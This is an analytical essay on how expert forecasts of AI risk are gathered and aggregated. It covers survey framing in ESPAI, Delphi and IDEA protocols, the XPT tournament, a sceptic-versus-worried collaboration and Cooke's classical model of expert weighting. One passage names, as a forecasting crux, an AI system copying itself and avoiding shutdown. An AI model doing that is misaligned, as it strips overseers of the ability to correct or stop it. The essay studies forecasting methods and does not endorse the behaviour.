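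A median that stays at 5% for seven years may reflect either settled opinion or a preference for round numbers. In 2023, about 42% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability below 5%, and 38% gave them at least 10%. The remaining fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and probably most of them answered exactly 5%. The median can't leave this range unless another 8% of respondents drop below 5% or another 12% rise to 10% or more, so opinion can shift a good deal without changing it. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

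### What the wording leaves open

The question doesn't define "extremely bad." It gives extinction only as an example, so each respondent has to decide whether a war that kills a billion people or a world dictatorship that lasts for centuries would count.

"Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is at least as open to interpretation. If people lived long, comfortable lives while AI systems made every important decision, one researcher might consider that the end of humanity as an independent species, while another might consider it a good outcome. Grace says in AI Impacts' FAQ that the team chose the broad phrase to include outcomes that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction. It may be a small part, since some respondents wrote in about other risks, and in her experience AI researchers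 often worry more about those. Headlines about a 5% "risk of extinction" therefore overstate what respondents said.

The word "causing" is also unclear. If terrorists used a chatbot to design a virus, or two countries fought a nuclear war over chip factories, respondents would disagree about whether AI was the cause.

The most important omission, I would argue on the glaciologists' example, is any equivalent of the fixed temperature.

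ESPAI doesn't specify what respondents should assume governments or developers will have done. One respondent may assume strict regulation and another none, so their answers would differ even if they agreed about the technology. The questions also differ in whether they assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The five-way question does and the extinction variants do not, so anyone who doubts that it will ever exist should give the extinction variants a lower probability.

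The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts about the period from 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios, one with business as usual and one in which governments and companies take pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. It also gave examples of what counts as catastrophic, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With the pragmatic steps, only five risks were still above 10%. The study could not have found this difference if its questions had not specified a scenario.

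The thresholds are less successful. One bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, and few people would consider that as bad as a million deaths. Because the thresholds are joined by "or", the answer depends on whichever is easier to reach, and a precise question can end up measuring something that nobody was worried about.

Small changes in wording also make surveys hard to compare. The organisers of the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* added a remark containing the word "unimpeded" to ESPAI's question, which may have raised the answers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey with a median of 2% used a similar but not identical question. The difference in wording may explain part of the gap between that 2% and ESPAI's 5%.

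### A part that is likelier than the whole

ESPAI's variants allow a simple check on whether respondents answered the question as written. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, and deliberate misuse is another, so extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction through AI advances in general. But the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general.

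Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the answers to the two questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues received 661 answers to the control question, with a mean of 19.4%, and 1,321 to the general one, with a mean of 16.2%. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is more than two and a half times its standard error of about 1.2 points. The medians were 10% and 5% in both 2022 and 2023.

A specific story about losing control may make extinction easier to imagine, which would raise people's estimates. Or some respondents may have read the question as conditional, asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control advanced AI. Either explanation would be a reason for caution in using the number, because the first would mean that the prompt partly shaped the probabilities and the second that the question was ambiguous.

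The 100-year limit made no difference to the median. Respondents may coherently think that nearly all of the danger lies within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. Grace draws a more modest conclusion in AI Impacts' FAQ, that if the typical researcher puts the risk within a century at 5%, the risk over all time must be at least 5%. That seems right, although it takes the 5% within a century at face value.

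### Two dates for the same event

ESPAI's questions about timing show much larger effects. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

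Occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Machines should therefore be able to do every job no later than they can do every task, but the forecasts put the milestone for jobs 69 years later. In both questions, respondents were told to consider what is feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. In 2022 the forecasts were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for jobs, a gap of 104 years. For comparison, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier over the year in which OpenAI released GPT-4 and many other companies launched chatbots.

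Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably made them more cautious in predicting when all jobs would be automated. Respondents may also have pictured more physical work when they read "occupation", or thought about adoption despite the instructions.

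Their forecasts also depended on whether a question fixed the probability or the number of years. For timing questions, AI Impacts randomly chose half of the respondents to estimate how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that the event would happen within fixed numbers of years, which were 10, 20 and 40 for machines that outperform people at every task. (Other questions used 50 instead of 40, a difference that began as a mistake in an earlier survey and that the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.) For these machines, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057.

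AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, so the groups should have had the same opinions on average. The numbers in the questions may have worked as hints. Asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will get there fairly soon, while asking about the next ten years leaves plenty of room for a low answer. The team found the same pattern in earlier rounds and doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. The much-quoted date of 2047 is thus a compromise between two forecasts 17 years apart. It also depends on how the analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps involve judgement.

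AI Impacts deserves some credit for randomising its wording and reporting the results, without which these contradictions would not be public. Bamber and colleagues gave all their experts the same questions, so nobody knows how much a different format would have changed the ice-sheet figures. Still, a glaciologist can check an estimate in millimetres against measurements, while an AI researcher has much less evidence for checking a predicted date.

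### Five per cent, or one in millions

The largest framing effect comes from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute reported with the XPT in 2023. According to Grace and colleagues, college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. One version of the question gave examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Estimates from this version were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from the ordinary format. A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

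The new version changed two things at once. It gave people examples to compare extinction with, all of them rare events, and its format made tiny probabilities easy to write down. People asked for a percentage usually choose a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, whereas people asked to fill in the X in "1 in X" can make their estimate ten times smaller by typing another zero.

If AI researchers behave in the same way, ESPAI's 5% might just be how people write "unlikely" on a percentage scale. Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that this is improbable. People who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it is unclear what those answers would mean if 5% really meant less than 1%. Grace also thinks it would be strange if many people had high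 estimates and many had minuscule ones, with hardly anyone in between.

She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has been seen only once, and that even if it were common among people with quantitative training, the lower answers might not be more reliable. If a few examples of rare events could permanently lower people's estimates, those who had thought about AI risk at length should have come across such examples and given lower figures, but in ESPAI they gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

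The argument about whole numbers is a good answer to the idea that respondents were merely rounding up, but a weaker one to the possibility that they had no particular probability in mind and chose one that seemed suitably small. A probability of 5% seems small on a percentage scale but enormous next to the odds of being struck by lightning. The comparison with people who have thought more about AI risk is also weak, since they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

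Grace is right that the experiment gives no reason to prefer 1 in 20 million. The lightning example could have lowered people's answers just as easily as the percentage scale could have raised them. But the experiment does suggest that many educated people have no stable estimate of this risk for a survey to measure. AI Impacts could easily test whether the same is true of AI researchers. It already assigns variants at random, so it could give a few hundred respondents the "1 in X" format, half of them with the examples and half without.

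### What one probability leaves out

ESPAI collects more detail about dates than about extinction. Respondents give three points on a probability curve, much as glaciologists do in structured elicitations, for when each milestone will be reached, but they give a single percentage for the risk of extinction.

A single percentage covers only one level of severity. With 5 °C of warming, the ice-sheet elicitation gave a 5% chance of less than 7 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100, a 50% chance of more than 51 cm and a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. An engineer can use the distribution behind these figures to estimate the chance that the rise will exceed what a sea wall is built for. If an expert answers that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similar, we still don't know how likely they think it is to cause a disaster that kills a million people, or a hundred million.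 In ESPAI's five-way question, experts divide the probability among better and worse outcomes, but there are no measurable boundaries between them.

A single probability doesn't show what the estimate rests on. A researcher who has studied the subject for years and one who has never considered it can both write 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* tried to address this by asking each model for a 90% interval around its probability. For a person, such an interval could indicate how far the estimate might move after a month of study. But it is hard to check, because whether or not extinction happens, the outcome would not show whether the right probability had been between 1% and 20%.

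A question more like the glaciologists' would ask for a quantity. The organisers could specify a scenario for regulation and ask experts for 5%, 50% and 95% values for the number of people who will have died by 2050 in accidents or attacks in which an AI system played an essential part. Experts would still argue about what "essential" means, but they could compare their answers with records of such incidents. The organisers could also ask for next year's figure.

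A question format that stops at the 95% value could still miss extinction entirely. If an expert thinks there is a 3% chance that everyone dies, their 95% value will be some smaller disaster, and their answer will look the same as one from an expert who puts the chance at zero. The ice-sheet questionnaire had a similar limitation, and Bamber and colleagues asked the experts separately whether any scenarios above their 95% values deserved attention. A survey of AI researchers would also need to ask for the 99% value, or for the probability of extinction alongside the range.

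## Letting experts discuss and revise their answers

Experts who talk before they commit to a number can clarify what a question means and share evidence that only one of them has, such as an unpublished measurement or a fault in a popular model. But talking can also make their answers worse. Junior scientists may defer to a famous colleague, or one confident speaker may wear the others down, so that the panel seems to agree when most members have only stopped objecting.

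Discussion can make every expert more accurate and still make the group's average less accurate. In the earlier example, 20 experts each had a typical error of 1, their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and their average had a typical error of about 0.58. Suppose a day of discussion reduces each expert's typical error to 0.9 but raises the correlation to 0.5, because they have all heard the same persuasive arguments. The typical error of the average is then 0.9 × √(0.5 + 0.5/20), or about 0.65. These numbers are invented, and if the correlation had risen only to 0.35, the average would have improved. Organisers therefore want experts to exchange information without copying one another's conclusions, so they usually let them talk together but answer in private.

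### Two days in Washington and London

Bamber and colleagues ran the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation this way. Before they arrived, the glaciologists knew the aims of the exercise and how the organisers would analyse their answers. On the first day they discussed the ice-sheet questions as a group, and then each worked alone. They answered the test questions, gave their ranges for the ice sheets, and answered a third set of questions about their reasoning, in which they ranked the processes they thought most important. There was no time limit, and most needed six to eight hours.

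That evening the organisers calculated two provisional results, one with equal weights and one with weights based on the test questions. They presented both on the second day, and the experts could discuss them and change their answers, but few did.

This may mean that the experts had already settled their views, that the useful discussion had taken place on the first day, or that experts who had each just written down 216 numbers didn't want to revisit them. The workshop results don't show which explanation is right, because the group discussion came before anyone recorded an answer, so there is no record of what the glaciologists would have written without it.

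The second day was still useful because Bamber and colleagues learned what had motivated many of the answers and used this to interpret the results. This partly addresses the IPCC's complaint about undocumented reasoning. The organisers also did not need a consensus, since they planned to combine the answers mathematically. On Greenland, 18 of the 22 experts attributed the recent acceleration in ice loss largely or entirely to outside forces such as warming. On West Antarctica, seven favoured outside forces, seven favoured natural variation and eight gave them equal weight, a split that a committee drafting a joint statement might have obscured with vague wording.

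Experts who answer privately can still influence one another. In Washington, the other experts could ask Rob DeConto how his ice-cliff model worked, but some may have found the model harder to dismiss with him in the room. Holding two separate workshops limited this influence, because a persuasive speaker in Washington could not sway the nine Europeans who met near London a month later.

### Delphi and IDEA

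The Delphi method does without a meeting. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early use of it in 1963, and most versions follow the same steps:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. Each expert reads the summary and keeps or revises their own answer.
4. The organisers repeat the last two steps until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out.

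When comments are anonymous, experts have to judge them by their arguments rather than their authors' reputations. But experts can still see where the middle of the group lies, and someone far from it may move closer without having learned anything. If the range of answers narrows, it is hard to tell whether experts corrected their mistakes or gave in to the group.

The IDEA protocol puts a conversation between two private answers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe it as a modified Delphi approach and use it in models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The letters stand for its four steps:

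1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and gives a first estimate, usually a low value, a high value and then a best guess.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names and asks what could explain the differences. The experts compare evidence and interpretations, but they don't have to agree.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second estimate.
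4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, often by taking the average.

An organiser who has both sets of estimates can measure how far the discussion moved people, which Bamber and colleagues could not do.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ran online from September to November 2025. Of its 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. They estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

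For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's answers, other experts' anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. The questionnaire also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

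Eighteen risks ended up with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone design a bioweapon could belong to both, so adding the percentages would not give the total risk.

The study's main text does not report how much the answers changed between rounds, so it is unclear whether the exchange of arguments affected the 21.5% figure or whether a single questionnaire would have produced the same number. The team has published its data, which may make it possible to check.

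The written comments did reveal problems with the questions. One risk concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the environment. The comments showed that experts had dealt with this mismatch in different ways, and the organisers left the item out of their main charts. One participant asked whether "harm" meant all damage involving an AI system or only damage beyond what would have happened without it. For example, a flawed medical formula might cause dozens of deaths a year and still be better than the available alternative. Such comments help readers interpret the numbers, although this one came too late to change the question.

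After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The study concludes that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements and suggests adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this in 2023, after two groups of forecasters failed to reach agreement in a larger tournament.

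### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The organisers wanted specialists and superforecasters to try to change one another's minds, and awarded prizes for good written reasons.

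The organizers also needed a way to reward forecasts about 2100 without waiting until then. For questions that would resolve after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how accurately they predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This gives participants a reason to study the opposing case, but it directly measures only how well they know other people's opinions.

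These are the final median forecasts for AI that Hadshar reports, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
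| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament's headline figures for extinction by 2100 are higher, at 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), these cover extinction from every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so they are not estimates of AI risk.

The XPT's 0.35% probability of a catastrophe by 2030 doesn't contradict the Delphi study's 21.5%, because the two used different definitions. A catastrophe in the XPT meant the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi study's threshold was 1 million deaths, and its experts could also count financial losses.

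The institute says that "few minds were changed" by these arguments, even among the most active participants. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) likewise reports "minimal convergence" over the tournament.

The format may be partly responsible. Several participants commented on it below the institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Most of that person's dozen teammates used anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to a commenter citing the tournament's report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

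People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. In the top fifth, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI specialists. This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right, because the top fifth included only 16 superforecasters and five specialists. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. On the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

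All of these forecasts are old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Eight weeks of looking for the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for a smaller and more intensive project. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were specialists worried about AI. The organisers found these specialists through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

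The sceptics and the worried group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small movement had little to do with the discussion in some cases. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

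The organisers tested several explanations for the gap. Neither misunderstanding nor different expectations for the next few years explained much of it, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

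A single question rarely does much better, for a reason that the institute's arithmetic makes clear. It imagines a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring piece of news. If the news arrives, this person's estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because the two possibilities must average out to today's 25%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

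So the most likely result is that a worried person becomes slightly more worried. If people knew of a question that would almost certainly make their views more similar, they would have adjusted their views already.

The two groups also wanted different evidence, so a discovery that changed one group's mind might not change the other's. The sceptics were waiting for demonstrations of harmful behaviour or new lethal technologies, while the worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

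The groups were much closer on the distant future. Both thought it likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. The sceptics put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The groups differed far more about timing. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

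The XPT forecasts show a similar pattern. The AI specialists' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but eight times for 2100. In a survey after the tournament, participants also estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour or change the world as profoundly) would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with about 0.2% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The specialists' median was 6%, compared with about 2%. The questions defined extinction slightly differently, but doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive seem to explain only part of the gap between the groups.

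Much of the rest came from general views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. In the XPT, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and pandemics, which offers some support for the explanation that general views played a part.

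One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen new evidence. But if everyone in a group takes cues from the others, the group can keep an opinion long after the original reasons for it have weakened.

The 22 participants were an unusual sample. The organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm, well-rehearsed opinions are hard to persuade. An AI researcher who has hardly thought about the question might change their answer much more in a week.

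### How to read a disagreement that lasts

Most ESPAI respondents are closer to that researcher than to the participants in the 2023 project, but AI Impacts has them answer alone, in about 16 minutes, with no chance to revise. Answering alone prevents one forceful person from swaying thousands of others, but it also means nobody can ask what "disempowerment" covers or point out that a forecast for automating all occupations is inconsistent with the forecast for all tasks.

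A discussion stage would probably remove some of those contradictions, but it might not change the main estimate much. The XPT's AI specialists gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 after months of work, while ESPAI's respondents gave 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but both figures are closer to each other than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. In these exercises, who took part affected the estimate far more than whether they could discuss it.

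The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't disagree if they start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and fully know each other's current probabilities. Real forecasters don't meet those conditions. When they still disagree after 80 hours of work, they may have started from different assumptions about the world, or some of them may be defending a position instead of assessing it. The institute found clear signs of different assumptions and says less rational motives may also have contributed.

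Readers can't infer from the persistent gap who is right, or that the truth lies between 0.12% and 20%, let alone halfway. They also can't conclude that the question is meaningless or that the specialists know nothing. The glaciologists still disagreed about West Antarctica after two days together, but satellites and better models may settle the matter. The AI forecasters' disagreement will be harder to settle because they don't agree on what evidence should count.

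They agree more about what to do. Hadshar reports that, before and after the XPT, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different global catastrophes. Both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

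## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

When experts still disagree after discussion, an organiser has to decide how much weight to give each of them. Reputation is a poor guide. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review describes a comparison of six expert panels in which colleagues' ratings of experts matched the experts' experience and publication records, but not their test performance. Bamber and colleagues therefore gave their glaciologists 16 questions with known answers and used the scores as weights.

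The climate elicitation used Cooke's classical model. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because analysts treat each expert as a statistical hypothesis and check how well it fits the data.

### Choosing the test questions

The test questions are called seed questions. For one of them, experts on Bamber and Aspinall's earlier ice-sheet panel had to estimate the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/2010, in kilograms per square metre. Climatic balance is roughly the snow a glacier gains minus what it loses by melting. Hardly anyone would remember the figure, but a glaciologist can work out a plausible range, and the questions about 2100 require the same skill.

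General-knowledge questions, such as Colson and Cooke's example of the population of Venice, don't work for scoring experts. Experts answer them no better than other people do, and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own subject.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, consider predictions the best seed questions. Analysts ask about a figure from the same field that will appear in an official report soon after the elicitation, so nobody can look it up. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts estimated fish catches and spending on angling in 2006 before US agencies published the figures. If no such report is due, analysts use unpublished or obscure past data, or questions from a neighbouring subject. A study of a parasite new to one oyster species used seed questions about the same parasite in another species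 and a related parasite in the same one. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, in the same format as the real questions, for a workshop of a day or more.

Good questions with known answers take a long time to find. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) recall in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that, for the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation, agreeing on the best set took longer than writing the candidates. The questions also have to convince outsiders, because a critic who thinks they are unrelated to the future of the ice sheets has no reason to accept weights based on the experts' answers to them.

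### Scoring accuracy

An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins: below the 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answer falls into these bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Suppose there are n seed questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell into each bin. The analyst calculates

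2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where an empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The result is zero if the shares match p exactly, and it grows as they move apart. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. (There are four bins, but the shares add up to one, so only three can vary freely.) The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value from this test, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

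With 16 seed questions, a perfect expert would on average have 0.8 answers in each outer bin and 7.2 in each inner one. The closest possible result is (1, 7, 7, 1). Each outer bin then holds 0.0625 of the answers and each inner bin 0.4375, so the statistic is

2 × 16 × [2 × 0.0625 × ln(0.0625/0.05) + 2 × 0.4375 × ln(0.4375/0.45)] ≈ 0.10

which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.99. The score falls quickly as more answers land outside the expert's 90% ranges:

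| True answers in the four bins | Number outside the 90% ranges | Statistic | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 7, 7, 1) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| (2, 6, 6, 2) | 4 | 2.95 | 0.40 |
| (3, 5, 5, 3) | 6 | 8.57 | 0.04 |
| (4, 4, 4, 4) | 8 | 16.3 | 0.001 |
| (5, 3, 3, 5) | 10 | 26.1 | 0.00001 |

The expert in the last row is badly overconfident, because their ranges should have contained about 14 of the 16 correct answers but contained only six.

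Kurowicka and colleagues stress that analysts use the p-value to score how well an expert's probabilities fit the data, not to accept or reject them as in an ordinary hypothesis test. Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical ranges for ten seed questions, but four of the first expert's medians are exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it, so the first expert's counts are (1, 6, 2, 1) and the second's are (1, 4, 4, 1). The first expert scores 0.39 and the second scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane would call both well calibrated and advise against treating the gap as meaningful. But the classical model turns these scores into weights, and would give the second expert roughly twice as much influence.

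The classical model scores all of an expert's answers together because adding up separate scores can hide a bad fit. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of someone who assigns heads a 50% chance on every coin toss. Scoring each toss separately gives this person the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. Comparing expected with observed frequencies shows that the 50% forecast fits the 100 heads poorly.

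### Informativeness and the cut-off

A glaciologist can avoid surprises by giving enormous ranges, but nobody could plan a sea wall with them. The classical model therefore also scores informativeness, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat background. For each question, the background runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretched if necessary to include the true answer, with another 10% added at each end. If rᵢ is the share of this background that lies in the expert's bin i, the score for the question is

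Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

An expert whose percentiles match those of the flat background scores zero. On a background from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. The analyst averages the scores over all the seed questions.

An expert's combined score is statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness. Experts below an accuracy cut-off get zero weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their combined scores. Accuracy dominates the product because it varies much more. Among the glaciologists, accuracy differed by a factor of millions and informativeness by at most a factor of three. Even if the overconfident expert in the last row of the table were three times as informative as the expert in the first row, they would get less than a thirty-thousandth of that expert's weight.

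The cut-off is there to make honesty the best strategy. Bamber and colleagues explain that with a cut-off, an expert gets the highest expected weight in the long run only by stating the percentiles they really believe. If an expert narrows their ranges to look more informative, more true answers fall outside them, and the accuracy score falls towards zero as the questions accumulate. Informativeness has no upper limit, so extremely narrow ranges could in principle make up for terrible accuracy. The cut-off prevents this by eventually reducing the expert's weight to zero. Exaggerating uncertainty also lowers the expected weight, because too few answers fall into the outer bins and the wide ranges are less informative.

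With only 16 questions, however, excessive caution lowers an expert's accuracy little. An expert with ranges so wide that no answer fell outside them, giving counts of (0, 8, 8, 0), would have an accuracy of 0.34. The same proportions over 100 questions would give 0.0001. A perfectly calibrated expert averages about 0.5, so honest ranges still score better than overly wide ones with 16 questions.

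The theory requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't determine its value, so analysts often choose it by trial. They score the pooled distribution on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, then raise the cut-off to drop the least accurate remaining expert and score the new pool. They repeat this and keep the cut-off whose pool has the best combined score.

### How the glaciologists did

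The glaciologists' accuracy scores spanned seven orders of magnitude. A score ten million times lower than 0.4 would mean that about 12 of the 16 true answers fell outside the expert's 90% ranges, if the misses were split evenly above and below those ranges. Even the lowest scorers were active ice-sheet researchers, so knowing the subject evidently didn't guarantee knowing how uncertain to be.

Eight experts scored above 0.01, six from the Washington workshop and two from the one near London. That is a fairly good result for this kind of test. In 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed, only 133 of 516 experts had an accuracy of at least 0.05, but most panels had at least one or two members who reached it. The best expert on a panel usually scored at least 10,000 times higher than the worst.

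For the ice sheets, the pooled score was highest with a cut-off of 0.399, which would have given weight to only two experts. Counts of (2, 6, 6, 2) produce a score of 0.399, so at least one of the two presumably had four answers outside their 90% ranges, when a perfectly calibrated expert would average 1.6. Bamber and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.01 so that both workshops would be well represented, and weighted the eight experts above it in proportion to their combined scores. This lowered the pooled score only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.480, and made the final ranges somewhat wider. Giving every expert the same weight would have made the 90% ranges very roughly twice as wide as in the two-expert version.

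Experts with zero weight still influence the pooled result, because their answers help set the background range for each question. Hanea and Nane report that in Bamber and Aspinall's earlier study, removing one zero-weight expert lowered the pooled result's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

Weighting experts by their scores can change the estimate a great deal. Before the 2018 workshops, the organisers tried out their methods with the experts from the earlier panel, asking about a world 3 °C warmer by 2100. When all nine experts counted equally, the pooled 95th percentile for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was 1,120 mm and the median was 581 mm. When the scoring put all the weight on two of them, these fell to 719 mm and 307 mm. A planner using the weighted result would prepare for 40 cm less sea-level rise in the bad case, so there should be good evidence that weighting improves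 the estimate.

### Evidence for and against weighting

Weighted combinations nearly always beat equal weighting on the seed questions that produced the weights. Colson and Cooke found this in 32 of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. But a method that gives more weight to the experts who did best on a test will score well on the same test, whether or not those experts have any lasting skill.

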